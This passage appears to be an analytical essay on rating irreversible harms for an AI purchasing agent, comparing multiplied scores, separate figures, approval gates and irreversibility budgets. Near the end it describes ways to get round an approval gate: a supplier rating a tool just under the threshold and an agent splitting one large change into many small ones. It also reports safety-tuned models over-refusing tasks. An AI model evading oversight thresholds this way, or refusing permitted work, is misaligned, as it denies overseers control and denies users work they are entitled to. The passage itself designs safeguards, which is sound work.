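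Multiplying a severity score by an irreversibility score can rank harms in an order that depends on how the severity scale is numbered. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5 and irreversibility from 1 to 3. A lost wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example of a harmless permanent loss, might score 2 × 3 = 6, while a dangerous infection from which the patient fully recovers scores 4 × 1 = 4. If each severity level instead stood for ten times as much harm as the one below, starting at 1, the tooth would score 10 × 3 = 30 and the infection 1,000 × 1 = 1,000.

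A multiplied score also doesn't help anyone choose a response. A manager who sees a 10 can't tell whether to fund an exit plan, ask for human approval or look for a second supplier. Multiplying seems the weakest of the four designs, except where the multiplier is a real quantity, such as the number of years or the share of a loss that nobody recovers, because the assessor is then calculating a total.

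### Reporting it separately

Separate figures are useful because many precautions change only one part of a total. A fire that destroys €3.6 million of stock has the same total as the rebuilt software, but the hospitals can make the software easier to switch away from, while they can't shorten a fire that is already over.

Suppose a €0.5 million exit plan pays for a standard record format and keeps some staff trained to order by hand. If the group has to replace the software, the plan cuts the time from 18 months to six and the cost from €3 million to €1 million, so the total falls from €3.6 million to €1.2 million (0.4 × 0.5 + 1). The plan is worth funding if the chance of needing it is above about 21% (0.5 / 2.4). The €3.6 million total alone is not enough to do this calculation.

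The group could also have the agent's permission to place orders expire after two years unless the latest drill shows that staff can manage without the agent. This limits how long a harmful arrangement can persist through inattention. The drawbacks include regular reviews and the risk of losing a useful system because someone missed a deadline. An expiry date also does little without an exit plan, because managers who can't run the hospitals without the agent will renew its permission whatever the drill shows.

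Companies can also use separate ratings to decide how much to automate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five properties of an action to set the highest level of automation permitted for it, and lists consequence and reversibility separately. It calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". This describes the gown order well, since a phone call and a fee solve the problem, but a reversible error can still cost enough to close a hospital.

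A high irreversibility rating doesn't always call for a precaution, because people can also lock in good arrangements. Sunstein notes that an irreversible change justifies special care only if it is for the worse and large enough. He describes a constitution as a way for people to give up flexibility on purpose, and a five-year contract with a second drip-bag supplier would do the same for the hospital group. The assessor should therefore rate reversibility only for harms. If people disagree about whether a change is good, the rating at least shows how hard the change would be to undo if it turned out to be bad.

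Separate figures can also mislead people who follow them over time. Suppose the agent causes 100 incidents a year, ten of them permanent. New checks prevent 80 reversible incidents and five permanent ones, leaving ten reversible and five permanent. The permanent share rises from 10% to 33%, although the number of permanent incidents halves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of the same effect with global catastrophes. If an intervention mainly prevents the recoverable ones, the chance of recovering from those that remain can fall even as the overall risk falls. The group should therefore report the number of permanent incidents as well as their share.

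### Using it as a gate

A gate is the only one of the four designs that can immediately stop a harmful action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 to R4, and its standard policy requires approval at R2 and above. By default, a tool that only reads data is R0, and one that reaches outside systems is R4. An unclassified tool is also R4, which is safer than the Canadian instruction to choose the lowest score when an answer is unknown.

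The scheme gives a company a reason to make actions reversible. If the company saves the current state before an action and explains how to restore it, the action can move down to R1. If the software can't confirm the backup beforehand, the action returns to its original class. This exception doesn't apply to disclosing information, which makes sense because a backup can't undo a leak.

Human approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the available actions and approval as a separate design choice. So a company that relies on approval may still need backups and an exit plan.

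Approval also takes time. Anthropic reported that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a week would need about 20 minutes of review if each approval took five minutes. If the gate stopped 20% of actions because nobody had classified the tools, review would take more than eight hours a week. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring this burden in human-seconds per authorized action, which would be 2.4 in the first case and 60 in the second. It also proposes recording how often the system requests approval unnecessarily.

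Reviewers who get too many requests may stop reading them carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people under pressure may quickly approve familiar actions. It still requires fresh confirmation for every destructive operation, such as deleting a whole folder, however often the agent has done it correctly before. That seems reasonable if such operations are rare. If an agent deletes folders often, the company would do better to have it move them to a recycle bin so they can be restored.

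Some consent rules are too cautious because they ignore magnitude. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates robot actions from 0 to 1 for irreversibility and requires fresh human consent for any action rated 0.7 or above, regardless of the system's other indicators. Its examples of irreversible actions include cutting into a patient and throwing things away. A robot that has to ask before throwing away an empty carton will annoy people, and they may turn off the consent requirement. Requiring consent only when the possible loss is also above a minimum would avoid this, but it would overlook small losses that can add up.

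AI models can also be too cautious. Shang and colleagues found that models tuned for safety refused more often than comparable models, even when they could have done the task safely. The leading models rarely refused in those cases, so a model can be cautious about irreversible actions without refusing everything. When a task had no safe solution, these models most often suggested an alternative, which for a deletion might be moving the files to an archive.

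For the worst harms, Nagaraj and Lee want a ban instead of an approval step. They argue that under any single score, a large enough benefit could justify a forbidden action, so they want to keep forbidden actions separate from heavily penalized ones. They also prove that no amount of review or rollback can replace prevention against irreversible harm, but the proof assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action. In their simulation, where reviewers can block such actions, review brings irreversible transfers below the chosen limit of one per thousand sessions.

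The number of sessions then matters more than the proof. Review alone still lets through about 6.6 irreversible transfers in every 10,000 sessions, or roughly 660 a year for a company with a million sessions a year and between one and two for a hospital with 2,000. The company has a strong reason to remove the agent's ability to make such transfers. The hospital might accept approval by a careful person if each transfer is small, but not if one could bankrupt it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that approval isn't possible when an action has to happen faster than a competent person can review it.

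A gate also gives companies a reason to game the ratings. If actions rated 0.7 or higher need approval, a supplier could rate its tool 0.69 to avoid interruptions, and an agent could split one large change into many small ones. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military AI, proposes an "irreversibility budget" that would help with splitting. Each action uses up part of the budget according to its irreversibility, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for authorizing a weapon's release. When the total reaches the limit, the agent has to stop until a person authorizes it to continue.

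The group might add 0.05 to the purchasing agent's total for each month that a drip-bag supplier gets no orders, and set a limit of 0.6. The agent would then have to stop and ask after 12 months, when a supplier with enough savings for 24 months could still recover. This works only if someone has recognized that a month without orders brings the supplier closer to closing. Otherwise every order scores 0, and the agent never reaches the limit.
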